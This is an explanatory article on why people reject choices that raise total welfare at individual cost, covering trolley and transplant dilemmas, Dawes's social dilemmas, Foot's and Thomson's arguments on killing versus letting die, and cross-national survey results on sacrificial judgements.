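# Individual versus aggregate utility in moral judgement: why people avoid choices that raise total welfare at personal cost

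## What does it mean for a choice to be best in total and bad for someone?

Moral philosophers have long argued about choices in which the option that does the most good overall leaves a particular person worse off. A hospital with too few ventilators might save the most lives by taking one away from a patient who is already using it. In an energy shortage, a household that turns down its thermostat is colder, but everyone's fuel lasts longer. Many people decline the option that is best overall in cases like these. Psychologists and economists have studied such decisions in experiments, using both hypothetical choices and choices with real money or real harm at stake.

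The hospital's doctors would impose the loss on a patient, while the household would bear it itself. A refusal therefore means something different in each case, but writers on the subject have often failed to distinguish the two.

### Adding up welfare

The *aggregate welfare* of an option is the sum of the benefits and losses to everyone the choice affects. *Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one with the greatest aggregate welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* names Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as its classic proponents. They held that an act is right if and only if the good minus the bad, summed over everyone, is greater than for any other act available to the agent at the time. They counted only pleasure as good and only pain as bad. Some later utilitarians sum satisfied preferences instead.

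The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading here, because a choice can make most people happier and still lower the total. If nine people gain 1 each and a tenth person loses 20, the total falls by 11, so a utilitarian would reject the choice.

Adding one person's gain to another person's loss makes sense only if both lie on a common scale. Suppose Jones wants something done and Smith wants it left undone. An observer can find out what each of them prefers by offering them a choice, but neither person's choices show whose preference is stronger. Philosophers have proposed many ways around this problem and still disagree about them.

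*Aggregation* means adding up the gains and losses of different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Someone can compare the size of harms without accepting aggregation. For example, they could agree that losing a leg is a thousand times as bad as a headache and still deny that 1,001 people each having a headache is worse than one person losing a leg. Some philosophers who judge acts only by their consequences add up the goods within each life but not across lives.

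On a *deontological* view, some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes two ways deontologists differ from utilitarians. They forbid some ways of treating other people, however much good would result. On the familiar versions, a person may not kill an innocent even to stop others from committing several such killings. Deontologists also limit the demands others can make on a person, by permitting people to pursue their own projects, or to save their own child first, when they could do more good elsewhere.

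### When someone else pays

In a *sacrificial dilemma*, the decider must either harm one person or let several others suffer a greater total harm. Suppose the choice affects six people other than the decider. If the decider acts, one of them loses 10 units of welfare and the other five each avoid a loss of 4. Acting prevents a total loss of 20 at the expense of a loss of 10, so aggregate welfare is 10 higher than if the decider did nothing, and a utilitarian would act.

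The person who loses 10 can reply that nobody else had more than 4 at stake. The result also depends on the common scale being accurate. If each unit this person loses is really worth more than two of anyone else's units, the choice lowers the total.

In real cases the harms are usually risks. In the summer of 2014 Kent Brantly, an American doctor working in Liberia, caught Ebola and was unlikely to survive without treatment in the United States. Bringing him back carried some risk of an outbreak that could kill many more people. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes the public debate, in which some Americans thought the country had a duty to save him and others thought it was right to keep him out. He came back and recovered. The country could have sacrificed him by doing nothing, whereas in most invented cases someone has to act to sacrifice a person.

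Three of those invented cases dominate the literature. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set them out in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), while taking up a puzzle that Philippa Foot had posed in 1967.

- *Switch case*: A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander, or in some versions a passenger, can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
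- *Footbridge case*: A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander is standing next to a very heavy man on a footbridge over the track. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man into its path, which will kill him.
- *Transplant case*: A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The surgeon can save the five only by killing him for his organs, and he has said no.

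Acting saves a net four lives in each of the three cases. Thomson held in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, but that nobody may push the man or cut up the young man. If the deaths are the only consequences that matter, aggregate welfare is the same in all three, so it cannot explain the difference. The cases also do not involve small gains outweighing a large loss, since each of the five stands to lose as much as the one person does.

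Psychologists use the philosophers' terms to classify answers. They call a response utilitarian if it picks the option with the least total harm, and deontological if it declines to cause the harm that option requires. Because this classification doesn't depend on motive, one can infer little from it about what the person was thinking. Gawronski and Ng explain that someone who would push the man may care a great deal about the five or may simply care little about killing. Someone who would leave him alone may be following a rule against killing, or may prefer not to act in any situation of this kind.

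### When the decider pays

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, though everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gives the example of pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were asked to cycle or walk. One car makes almost no difference to the air, so each resident does better by driving, whatever the neighbours do. But if everyone drives, everyone is worse off than if they had all cycled.

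A small game has the same structure. Each of four players has 10 and may put it into a pot or keep it. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. If all give, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each still has 10. If three give and one does not, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15. The three givers end with 15 each, and the fourth, who kept the original 10, ends with 25.

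| Number of other players who give | A player who keeps ends with | A player who gives ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 |

In every row, a player ends up with 5 more by keeping the 10 than by contributing it. A contribution of 10 is doubled to 20 and split equally among the four players, so the giver gets 5 back and loses 5 overall. The other three gain 15 between them. Each contribution therefore raises aggregate welfare by 10, the same amount as the sacrifice among the six people.

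Dawes states the general conditions as two inequalities. Let D(m) be the payoff to a player who defects (here, keeps the money) when m players cooperate, and let C(m) be the payoff to a cooperator when m players cooperate, that player included. In a group of N people there is a social dilemma if

D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

In the pot game, D(m) is 10 + 5m and C(m + 1) is 5 + 5m, so the first condition holds for every m. The second holds because 10 is less than 20.

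Both conditions compare a player's payoff only with other payoffs to the same player. Dawes preferred this definition partly because it avoids having to weigh a driver's convenience against a cyclist's bad air. Each of the four players can see that they get more when everyone gives than when everyone keeps, without needing a common scale to compare people. The sacrifice among the six isn't better for each person in this way, because one of them ends up 10 worse off however well the other five do.

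### What a refusal reveals

A decider who refuses to impose the loss of 10 gains nothing by refusing, so the natural explanation is a moral objection to harming one person to benefit others, or perhaps a reluctance to intervene at all. A player who keeps the money in the pot game ends up 5 better off, so self-interest is enough to explain that choice.

This explanation is not always right, though. A player who gives while the other three keep ends with 5, half of what everyone started with, so players may keep their money for fear of being the only one to give. Dawes suggests that people need some reason to believe that others will not defect before they cooperate. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight play a single round for substantial sums of money. When group members could talk to each other, 72% of choices were cooperative, compared with 31% when they could not. Talking did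 not change the payoffs, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference.

One reason people confuse the two refusals is that a consistent utilitarian would make neither, and would both harm the one and hand over the 10. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) asked whether ordinary people who lean towards the first choice also lean towards the second. They called the willingness to harm some people for the greater good "instrumental harm", and equal concern for everyone's welfare, at whatever cost to oneself, "impartial beneficence". To measure the two separately, they built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire of nine statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reproduces the list, which includes the statements that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is a necessary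 means to helping several others, and that a person must give up their own leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency.

Kahane and colleagues found that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent tendencies in the general population. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. The two tendencies were closely associated only among moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers are more likely to accept utilitarianism, which combines them.

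Questionnaires measure what people say about themselves, but an experiment with real stakes supports the same conclusion. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 people, mostly students, two sets of tasks. In one set, a good result generally required a dubious means. For instance, participants could send 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer only by lying to another participant, who lost out as a result. The lie did not affect their own pay. In the other set, participants chose between money for themselves and money for others. People who gave in one of these self-versus-others games tended to be generous in the rest, but their generosity did not predict whether they would accept a dubious means. The choices about means also hardly correlated with one another, so there may be no single trait of scrupulousness that generosity could be related to.

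### Four questions about the same choice

Researchers ask people at least four questions about these choices: whether the choice is permissible, whether it is required, whether they would make it, and whether they would accept a rule that requires it. The same person can answer these questions differently without being confused.

Thomson distinguishes what a person may do from what a person must do. She described a driver who could steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. Everyone she asked said that the driver may do it. Some said that the driver must, but others disagreed and felt some discomfort at the idea. A strict utilitarian doesn't make this distinction, because the best act is required and anything worse is forbidden. So a person who says "you may, but you don't have to" gives what psychologists call a utilitarian response while rejecting the utilitarian view.

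Many experiments blur this by asking whether an act is "appropriate". *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* objects that a yes could mean the act is either permissible or required. *Moral judgment reloaded* cites an earlier finding that people judge transgressions more severely when the question uses "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it uses "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

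The third question is what people would do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants responded to 24 dilemmas by answering either "Is it acceptable to…?" or "Would you do…?" Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. The number of people who would benefit affected neither. So someone can think it acceptable to sacrifice one person for several and still be unwilling to sacrifice a brother.

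The two structures also differ in whether people have a selfish reason to vote for a binding rule. In the pot game, a player who keeps the 10 when free to choose can sensibly vote for a rule that makes all four give, since everyone then has 20 instead of 10. Dawes cites the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase for this, "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", and adds that enforcement costs something. With four players the rule creates 40 in extra welfare, so it is worth having only if enforcement costs less than that. A rule that forced the exchange among the six people would still leave one of them 10 worse off, and that person has no selfish reason to vote for it unless the vote comes before anyone knows who will lose.

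## What did Thomson argue in 1976 about killing and letting die?

The person who ends up 10 worse off in the exchange among the six can complain, but such a complaint doesn't always give the others a reason to stop. Thomson (1976) tried to work out when it does in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. In her cases, the losses are the deaths of people other than the decider. She was answering the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who had argued in 1967 that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them.

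### Foot's tram driver and judge

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used cases about adults to find the principles at work when people's interests conflict. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. In another, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge punishes someone for a certain crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man.

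The driver and the judge would each cause one death to save five people. Foot thought the driver should obviously steer towards the one man, but that most people would be appalled if the judge framed somebody.

Catholic moral thinkers had an explanation, the *doctrine of double effect*. It distinguishes what people directly intend, which they aim at as an end or a means, from what they obliquely intend, which they foresee but do not aim at. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes bring about obliquely what they may not directly intend. The driver foresees the workman's death but does not need it. If the man survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not climb down and kill him. The judge needs the innocent man to die, and if the hanging failed, he would have to find another way to kill him.

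Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but she had come to doubt it. One difficulty was deciding what counts as part of someone's aim. Suppose a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They might say they only want to blast him out of the cave and merely foresee his death. Foot thought the doctrine's defenders would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how to distinguish what people aim at from what they merely foresee.

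She also described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas. Making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would help no one, so nobody would directly intend it, but making the gas still seems wrong.

Foot's own explanation relies on two kinds of duty. A *negative duty* is a duty to refrain from something, such as killing or robbing, while a *positive duty* is a duty to help, a term Foot stretched to cover acts of charity. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he weighs only negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital would each have to injure one man to help five. The duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help, so the driver's case doesn't justify what they would do.

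Foot thought that someone who must choose between helping one person and helping several should help the several. If one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, the doctor should treat the five. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a note that followed Foot's essay, denied this because none of the five could say that the doctor owed him the drug.

Foot did not claim that injuring one person for the sake of others is always wrong, however great the benefit. She also didn't claim that negative duties only forbid actions. She thought people would probably see withholding food from a beggar because researchers need bodies as breaking a negative duty, even though the beggar dies through an omission.

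### Alfred and Bert

Some philosophers denied that killing is worse than letting die, and Thomson began with the kind of argument they favoured. Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead, but she puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee, thinking it is cream. Bert has the antidote and keeps it from her. The cases are as alike as possible except that Alfred kills his wife and Bert lets his die. Bert seems just as bad as Alfred, so these philosophers conclude that killing isn't worse.

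Thomson agreed about Bert but thought the argument was bad. According to the course notes *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), she replied that people who call killing worse than letting die can't mean that it is worse in every matched pair of cases. General comparisons rarely work like that. For example, stabbing people is worse than tickling them. A man who tickles his wife because he knows it will stop her heart, and wants it to, is as bad as a man who stabs his wife, but nobody would infer from this that stabbing is no worse than tickling.

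The example of Alfred and Bert therefore refutes only a very strong version of the view. Killing could still be worse than letting die in many of the cases that matter, and the argument does not show which ones.

### Why a passenger is trouble for Foot

Thomson's next cases involve people with ordinary motives. Charles is a surgeon whose patient needs a heart, and he could get one by killing a healthy person with the same rare blood type. David is the surgeon in the Transplant case. Charles would only swap one life for another. David would save a net four lives, but he is still not permitted to operate.

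Thomson compared the surgeon with the tram driver and called the resulting puzzle the trolley problem. Foot is usually credited with this contrast, but Mahon (2021) points out in *Murderer At The Switch* that Foot never compared the two directly. She did ask why doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient but may not kill someone for spare parts.

In Thomson's version, Edward, the trolley driver, can steer away from five people and into one. Foot's theory easily accounts for this case because Edward kills whichever way he goes. Thomson concluded that Edward may turn the trolley, but not that he must, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than Foot's.

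Then she changed one detail. In the Switch case, Frank is a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die but doesn't kill them, because he isn't driving. If he turns the trolley, he kills one. Like David, he has to weigh a negative duty not to kill one person against a positive duty to save five. On Foot's principles, Frank may not turn the trolley, just as David may not operate. Thomson assumed that anyone who would let Edward turn his trolley would also let Frank turn his.

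The teaching page *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* raises the possibility that leaving the trolley alone is itself an act that harms the five. This could defend Foot, because it would put Frank in Edward's position. But if Frank harms the five by doing nothing, it is hard to see why David doesn't harm his five patients in the same way. The contrast between the driver and the surgeon would then need another explanation.

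A defender could also accept that Frank must leave the trolley alone, or point out that Foot never said her two kinds of duty were the only principles involved. Frank's case shows at most that these duties cannot explain all of the judgements by themselves.

### George, Harry and Irving

George is the bystander in the Footbridge case, and Thomson presumed that he may not push the heavy man. His case removes the differences between railways and hospitals, because he and Frank each face a runaway trolley that threatens five people, and each can save them by killing one person. Any explanation of why David may not operate should also explain why George may not push the man.

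In two of Thomson's examples, Harry and Irving are American presidents. Harry learns that the Russians have launched an atom bomb towards New York. He can save the city only by deflecting the bomb to Worcester, a much smaller city. Irving faces the same attack but can't deflect the bomb. He can only drop an American bomb on Worcester, and the blast will destroy the Russian one. Thomson thought most people would feel that Harry may deflect the bomb, but that Irving may not drop one.

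This result is odd if only the deaths matter, because New York survives and Worcester doesn't whether Harry or Irving acts. Each man would kill people he could have left alone, and each could do it from a desk, without laying hands on anyone as George would. So physical contact can't be what makes Irving's act wrong.

### The health-pebble and the picnic

To explain these judgements, Thomson turned from distributing harms to distributing a good. Six dying people are stranded on a beach. A magical stone, the Health-Pebble, is floating towards one of them, who needs all of it to recover. Each of the other five needs only a fifth. A swimmer nearby could send the stone towards the five instead.

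Thomson thought the answer depends on the six people's claims as well as on the number of lives saved. A *claim* is a person's moral title to a good, or to be spared a harm, and it may be weaker than a right. Suppose the five are villains who made the one person ill. He doesn't own the stone and may have no right to it, but he has a better claim to it than they do, so the swimmer should let it reach him. If it had been floating towards the five, the swimmer might even be allowed to redirect it to him. If all six have equal claims, the swimmer may send the stone to the five.

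The test is whether the one person has more of a claim than *any* of the five has, so it compares him with each of them separately. A sixth villain would add another life to the total, but his claim would be no stronger than those of the other villains.

Thomson also argued that people can have unequal claims against being harmed. In another version of the trolley story, the five people on the main track are regular workmen whose employer has warned them of the dangers and pays them extra for the risk. The person on the side track is eating lunch at a picnic spot that the mayor set up and guaranteed to be safe from trolleys. He would never have gone there without that guarantee. Thomson thought he had a stronger claim than the workmen to be spared, perhaps strong enough to permit the driver to stay on course and kill the five.

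The earlier verdicts about Edward, Frank and Harry, and about the sacrifice among the six people, therefore rested on the assumption that nobody involved had a special claim. Before comparing a loss of 10 with a saving of 20, people need to know whether the person who would lose the 10 is there because somebody promised that they would not lose it.

### Acting on the threat and acting on the person

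The heavy man has no more claim to be spared by the trolley than the five people on the track, so unequal claims don't explain why pushing him is wrong. Thomson answered that it matters what the agent does to distribute a good or a threat better. If the one person has no stronger claim than any of the others, he "cannot complain if we do something to it", meaning the good or threat, but he can complain if we do something to him.

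| Case | What the agent would do | What the agent acts on | Thomson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward, the driver | Steer the trolley towards one person | The trolley | May |
| Frank, the passenger | Turn the trolley towards one person | The trolley | May |
| Harry | Deflect the Russian bomb onto Worcester | The bomb | May |
| David, the surgeon | Cut up a healthy person | The person | May not |
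| George, on the footbridge | Push a man in front of the trolley | The person | May not |
| Irving | Drop another bomb on Worcester | The people of Worcester | May not |
| The picnicker | Turn the trolley towards someone with a guarantee of safety | The trolley | May not, because his claim is stronger |

In the ordinary sense of the words, Frank does do something to the person on the side track, since he kills him. Barnwell (2010), in *Trolley Cases and Being “in the Realm”*, notes that Thomson admitted the distinction was a bit unclear. Barnwell takes it to be between diverting an existing threat and bringing a new threat to bear on someone. This fits Irving's case, since he adds a second bomb, but it doesn't quite fit George's, because the trolley is already a threat when George arrives and he moves a man into its path.

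Thomson allowed that Foot might be right to rank negative duties above positive ones. But she concluded that nobody can settle questions about abortion, euthanasia or scarce medical resources simply by saying that killing is worse than letting die. Answering them requires looking at the claims people have and at how the agent would bring about the better result.

Thomson's paper reports no experiment, though people sometimes cite it as a finding about how people behave. She relied on her own reactions and on guesses about other people's. *Case Study 2* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, collects the phrases she used, such as "My intuition tells me that" and "Most people, I think". She also doesn't claim that people avoid losses to themselves. In her examples, David, Edward, Frank and George all decide what will happen to other people, and none of them would lose anything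 through the rescue. Thomson was arguing about when a better overall outcome is enough to justify what someone does to another person.

Experiments could still affect Thomson's argument indirectly. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* separates the question of why Edward may turn the trolley from the question of why people think he may, and finds no sign that Thomson cared about the second. But she used her verdicts on the cases as premises. If psychologists showed that those verdicts came from something morally unimportant, the premises would lose support. The paper also tentatively replies that it makes no moral difference whether an agent acts on a threat or on a person. A reader who agrees has to decide whether they are more confident of that than of the verdicts about David and Frank.

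### Is deflecting a threat different from creating one?

In *Tooley and the Trolley*, Fischer (1991) tested the part of the theory that depends on claims. The philosopher Michael Tooley had understood Thomson's solution as saying that the healthy person has the best claim to his own organs, whereas everyone near the tracks has an equal claim not to be hit. Fischer replied with a case called Scan, in which five people are dying of a disease. Doctors could get the information they need to cure them by scanning a hospital visitor's brain, but the scan would kill the visitor.

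If it is wrong to cut up the young man in the Transplant case, it seems equally wrong to scan the visitor, even though nobody would be taking the visitor's organs or giving his property to someone else. If the explanation is that he has a claim not to be killed by someone operating a device, then the workman on the side track has the same claim against a bystander who operates a switch, and turning the trolley is wrong too.

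Thomson's proposal does better here than Tooley's version, because the doctors would be doing something to the visitor. Fischer's other suggestion is harder to answer. Perhaps there is no moral difference between the bystander directing a train onto someone and the doctors directing rays onto someone. If there isn't, and scanning the visitor is no worse than cutting up the young man, it may be permissible to save the five in all of these cases. Fischer called this possibility scandalous and stressed that he had not argued for it. Thomson's defenders still have to explain why it matters so much that the train was already moving and the rays were not.

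Barnwell objected with cases in which redirecting a threat seems wrong. In one, a crane operator can lower a section of bridge onto the track so that a runaway trolley slides down it and misses five people, but the trolley will kill a workman standing on the section. Barnwell says the operator does nothing to the workman. This is doubtful, because the operator lowers him into the trolley's path, which is much like what George does to the man on the footbridge.

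Barnwell's case of the bewitched lion is more convincing. There are 100 people in one cage and 96 in another, and the lion will kill everyone in whichever cage it sees first. It has already seen the 100 and entered their cage when Alex pulls it out and points it at the 96. Alex acts only on the lion. Barnwell finds this worse than turning the lion's head before it has seen either cage, although both actions save a net four lives. He suggests that the 96 were out of danger once the lion had chosen, and that it is impermissible to put someone who is out of danger back into it.

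On this view, a person on a side track is still in danger until the trolley passes the fork, because trolleys normally go either way. But it is hard to decide what counts as normal. Harry's bomb was already on its way to New York, so Worcester might seem to have been out of danger. Barnwell answers that deflection is a normal part of missile warfare, but this answer seems to have no support apart from the wish to let Harry act.

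### The 1985 revision

In a footnote to her 1985 article, Thomson says she was "blundering around in the dark" in the 1976 paper. In the new article, she replaced Frank with a bystander who happens to be walking past the switch and has no connection with the trolley. She thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, and took this to refute the claim that killing one person is worse than letting five die.

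She also considered whether the surgeon's case would change if he were to blame for his patients' illness. Suppose he poisoned all five because he was named in their wills, and now he repents. If he doesn't operate, they will die and he will have killed five people, but if he cuts up the young man to save them, he will have killed only one. Thomson agreed that killing five is worse than killing one, but she thought he still may not operate. His choice now is between killing one person and failing to save five, and he may not kill the young man merely to improve his own moral record.

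### Using a person as a means

Thomson then tried Immanuel Kant's idea that people must never treat a person merely as a means. Under her proposed test, an agent who saves five people but kills one *uses* that person only if the rescue would have been impossible had that person ceased to exist just before the agent started. The surgeon needs the young man's organs to save the five, so he uses the young man. The bystander could turn the trolley just as well if the side track were empty, so he does not use the workman there.

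Thomson thought this explanation fails if the track is changed slightly. In the *loop variant*, the side track rejoins the main line so that a trolley sent along it would reach the five from the other side. The man on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop the trolley. If he vanished, turning the trolley would save nobody, so by the test the bystander uses him just as the surgeon uses the young man. Thomson argued that a bit of extra track can't make a major moral difference, so the bystander may still turn the trolley, and using a person can't be what makes the surgeon's act wrong.

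Foot's gas case creates a separate problem for the test. The hospital doesn't need the patient whom the fumes would kill, so it would not be using him, but it still must not make the gas.

The argument from the loop variant depends on the judgement that turning the trolley there is permissible. Thomson acknowledged that some people are less comfortable turning it there than in the ordinary Switch case. Someone who thinks it wrong to use people could reply that the extra track does matter, because the five on the loop survive because the trolley hits a man, whereas in the ordinary case they survive because it goes elsewhere.

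### Her appeal to rights

Thomson now relied on rights instead of claims. She accepted the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that greater total utility is not enough to justify an act that infringes someone's right. The simplest solution would be that the surgeon infringes a right and the bystander doesn't.

Thomson could find no good argument for this. If the main track were empty, a bystander who turned the trolley onto the workman would surely infringe his right to life. If the workman loses this right because five other people need saving, the young man at the clinic should lose his for the same reason. Saying that workmen accept the risks of their job does not help either, since turning the trolley would still be permissible if all six people were children.

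She therefore supposed that the bystander does infringe the workman's right, and wrongs him, but may do so. This would explain why some people feel uneasy about turning the trolley and deny that anyone has to. To explain why the surgeon has no such permission, she pointed to how the bystander saves the five:

- The bystander takes the very thing that threatens the five and makes it threaten the one instead.
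- The steps needed to do this do not themselves infringe any important right of the one person.

The hospital may not make the gas because the five are in danger from their illnesses, whereas the sixth patient would die from the fumes. If lethal fumes from the building next door were already drifting towards the five, the hospital may deflect them towards the one. In the Footbridge case, the same trolley would threaten the heavy man, but toppling him off the bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. By contrast, sending a trolley down a track wrongs nobody if it hits no one. Making the man fall by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on would be no better than pushing him, since the plan works only if he topples.

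Thomson was less sure about small infringements, such as crossing the workman's land to reach the switch or borrowing his nail file to work it. Other people told her that these would be permissible, and she accepted their view. In the picnic case, the mayor himself is at the switch, and she thought it plain that he may not turn the trolley onto someone who had relied on his promise. She was surprised that some of the same people disagreed, and concluded that they took the right less seriously than she did.

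The revised theory also covers threats made by other people. If a villain says he will bring a ceiling down on five people unless we send lethal fumes into another person's room, we must refuse, because there is no existing danger to redirect. But if he has already set a trolley rolling towards the five, we may turn it towards one person. Foot had reached a similar conclusion about a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one.

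*Case Study 2* quotes a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm that is a problem for Thomson's theory. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. Someone can push the turntable to carry them clear, but it will hit and kill a bystander. The trolley never threatens the bystander, so Thomson's permission to redirect a threat doesn't apply. If pushing the turntable is still acceptable, the permission is too narrow.

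Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why people may redirect a danger towards fewer people but may not save the same number in other ways. She found the idea plausible mainly because it permits the acts that seem permissible and rules out those that don't. Her theory therefore depends heavily on her verdicts about the cases, and Mahon notes that by 2008 she had decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.

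## How many people reject sacrificing one to save more?

Thomson could only guess how many people shared her verdicts. Psychologists have since asked tens of thousands of people about the same trolley cases. The cases are hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people would do if the harm were real.

### The Moral Sense Test and the BBC poll

The best-known percentages come from the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from about 5,000 people who visited it between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Each read four scenarios and said whether it was morally permissible for the character to act. The researchers compared the scenarios using only each person's first answer, so that no earlier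 scenario could affect it.

In the Switch case, 89% said a passenger may turn the train towards one person, but only 11% said a bystander may shove the heavy man in the Footbridge case. Cohen's *w*, which measures how strongly people's answers depend on which case they read, was 0.78. A value of 0 means no connection, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 large. The split looked similar across sex, age, education and religion.

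An online BBC survey found a smaller gap. Di Nucci reports in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* that about 77% of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley and about 73% thought it impermissible to push the man. If all the other respondents thought pushing him was permissible, the gap was about 50 percentage points, compared with 78 on the Moral Sense Test. Participants in both surveys chose to take part, so the figures don't represent any country's population.

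### Differences between countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, had a much larger sample of about 70,000 volunteers. They answered in ten languages on the Moral Machine, a website designed mainly to study choices about self-driving cars. All of them saw the Switch case, Thomson's loop variant and the Footbridge case, in random order. Pictures showed the two possible outcomes, and the question was "What should the man in blue do?" Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the Switch case, 72% in the loop variant and 51% in the Footbridge case.

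The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied. The gap between the Switch case and the loop variant was fairly uniform. The countries with the most respondents differed little on that gap but much more on the one between the loop variant and the Footbridge case, which suggests that culture has a stronger influence on whether people would push the man.

Participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person to save more than participants in China or Japan were. But willingness in the United States was among the highest in the West, and willingness in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. Comparing only these countries may therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West.

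Acceptance was also higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. The correlation was 0.67 for the Switch case, 0.56 for the loop variant and 0.64 for the Footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who cannot easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, and it came mostly from the Asian countries.

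Half of these participants would push the man, but only 11% on the Moral Sense Test thought it permissible. Age may partly explain the difference. Earlier research found that 45% to 60% of people born after 1990 accept the sacrifice in such cases, and the Moral Machine's visitors were young. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were under 32, 75% were men and 73% had been to college. The websites also asked different questions, and the Moral Machine's percentages include answers people gave after seeing the other cases.

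Surveys of random samples are less open to this problem. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) surveyed random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia. In the Switch case, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese participants chose to act. In the Footbridge case, 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese participants did.

| Survey | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, website visitors | 89% | 56% | 11% |
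| BBC, online poll | 77% | – | about 27% |
| Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, United States | 81% | – | 39% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, China | 52% | – | 22% |

The American figures for the Switch case are close to those from the websites, but Chinese participants were almost evenly divided. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar pattern in two small samples of 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, who gave ratings from 0 to 100. Both groups were more in favour of acting in the Switch case than in the Footbridge case. In the Switch case, the Chinese ratings were 0.31 of a standard deviation lower than the English ones. In the Footbridge case, the difference was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. The Chinese sample was younger and included more women, so culture may not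 account for the whole difference.

All these surveys required an internet connection or relied on populations that researchers can easily reach. *Small-scale utilitarianism* instead studied a horticultural population in Nicaragua, and also found high acceptance of the sacrifice. This is some evidence against the idea that only people in rich, industrial societies accept it.

### Physical force and harm as a means

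The Switch and Footbridge cases differ in several ways. The man on the footbridge dies from a push, and his body stops the trolley. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one at a time.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated in 45 countries experiments that Joshua Greene and others had published in 2009. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save five. To test whether physical force affected the ratings, the researchers compared pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole and dropping him from it with a switch. His body stops the trolley in both cases. To test whether using the harm as a means affected the ratings, they compared the footbridge version that uses a switch with the ordinary Switch case, where the one person's death does nothing to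 save the five.

The table shows how much each change lowered the average rating. The figures in brackets are Cohen's *d*, the same difference measured in standard deviations. The researchers grouped the countries according to an earlier study of moral preferences.

| Countries | Using force | Using the death as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 points (0.38) | 0.99 points (0.41) |
| Southern | 1.10 points (0.51) | 1.47 points (0.64) |
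| Western | 0.59 points (0.29) | 1.46 points (0.70) |

Both changes made the act less acceptable in all three groups. Touching the man made no detectable difference by itself, since participants judged pushing him by hand much like pushing him with a pole.

These results come from 19% of the 27,502 people who finished the survey. The researchers left the rest out of the main analysis, often because those participants already knew about such dilemmas. When the researchers included everyone, both effects remained, but the effect of using the death as a means fell from 0.70 to 0.34 in Western countries and from 0.41 to 0.17 in Eastern ones.

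The comparison is also imperfect because the agent diverts a trolley in the Switch case but moves a man into its path in the footbridge case. Thomson thought this difference mattered, so the ratings may partly reflect it.

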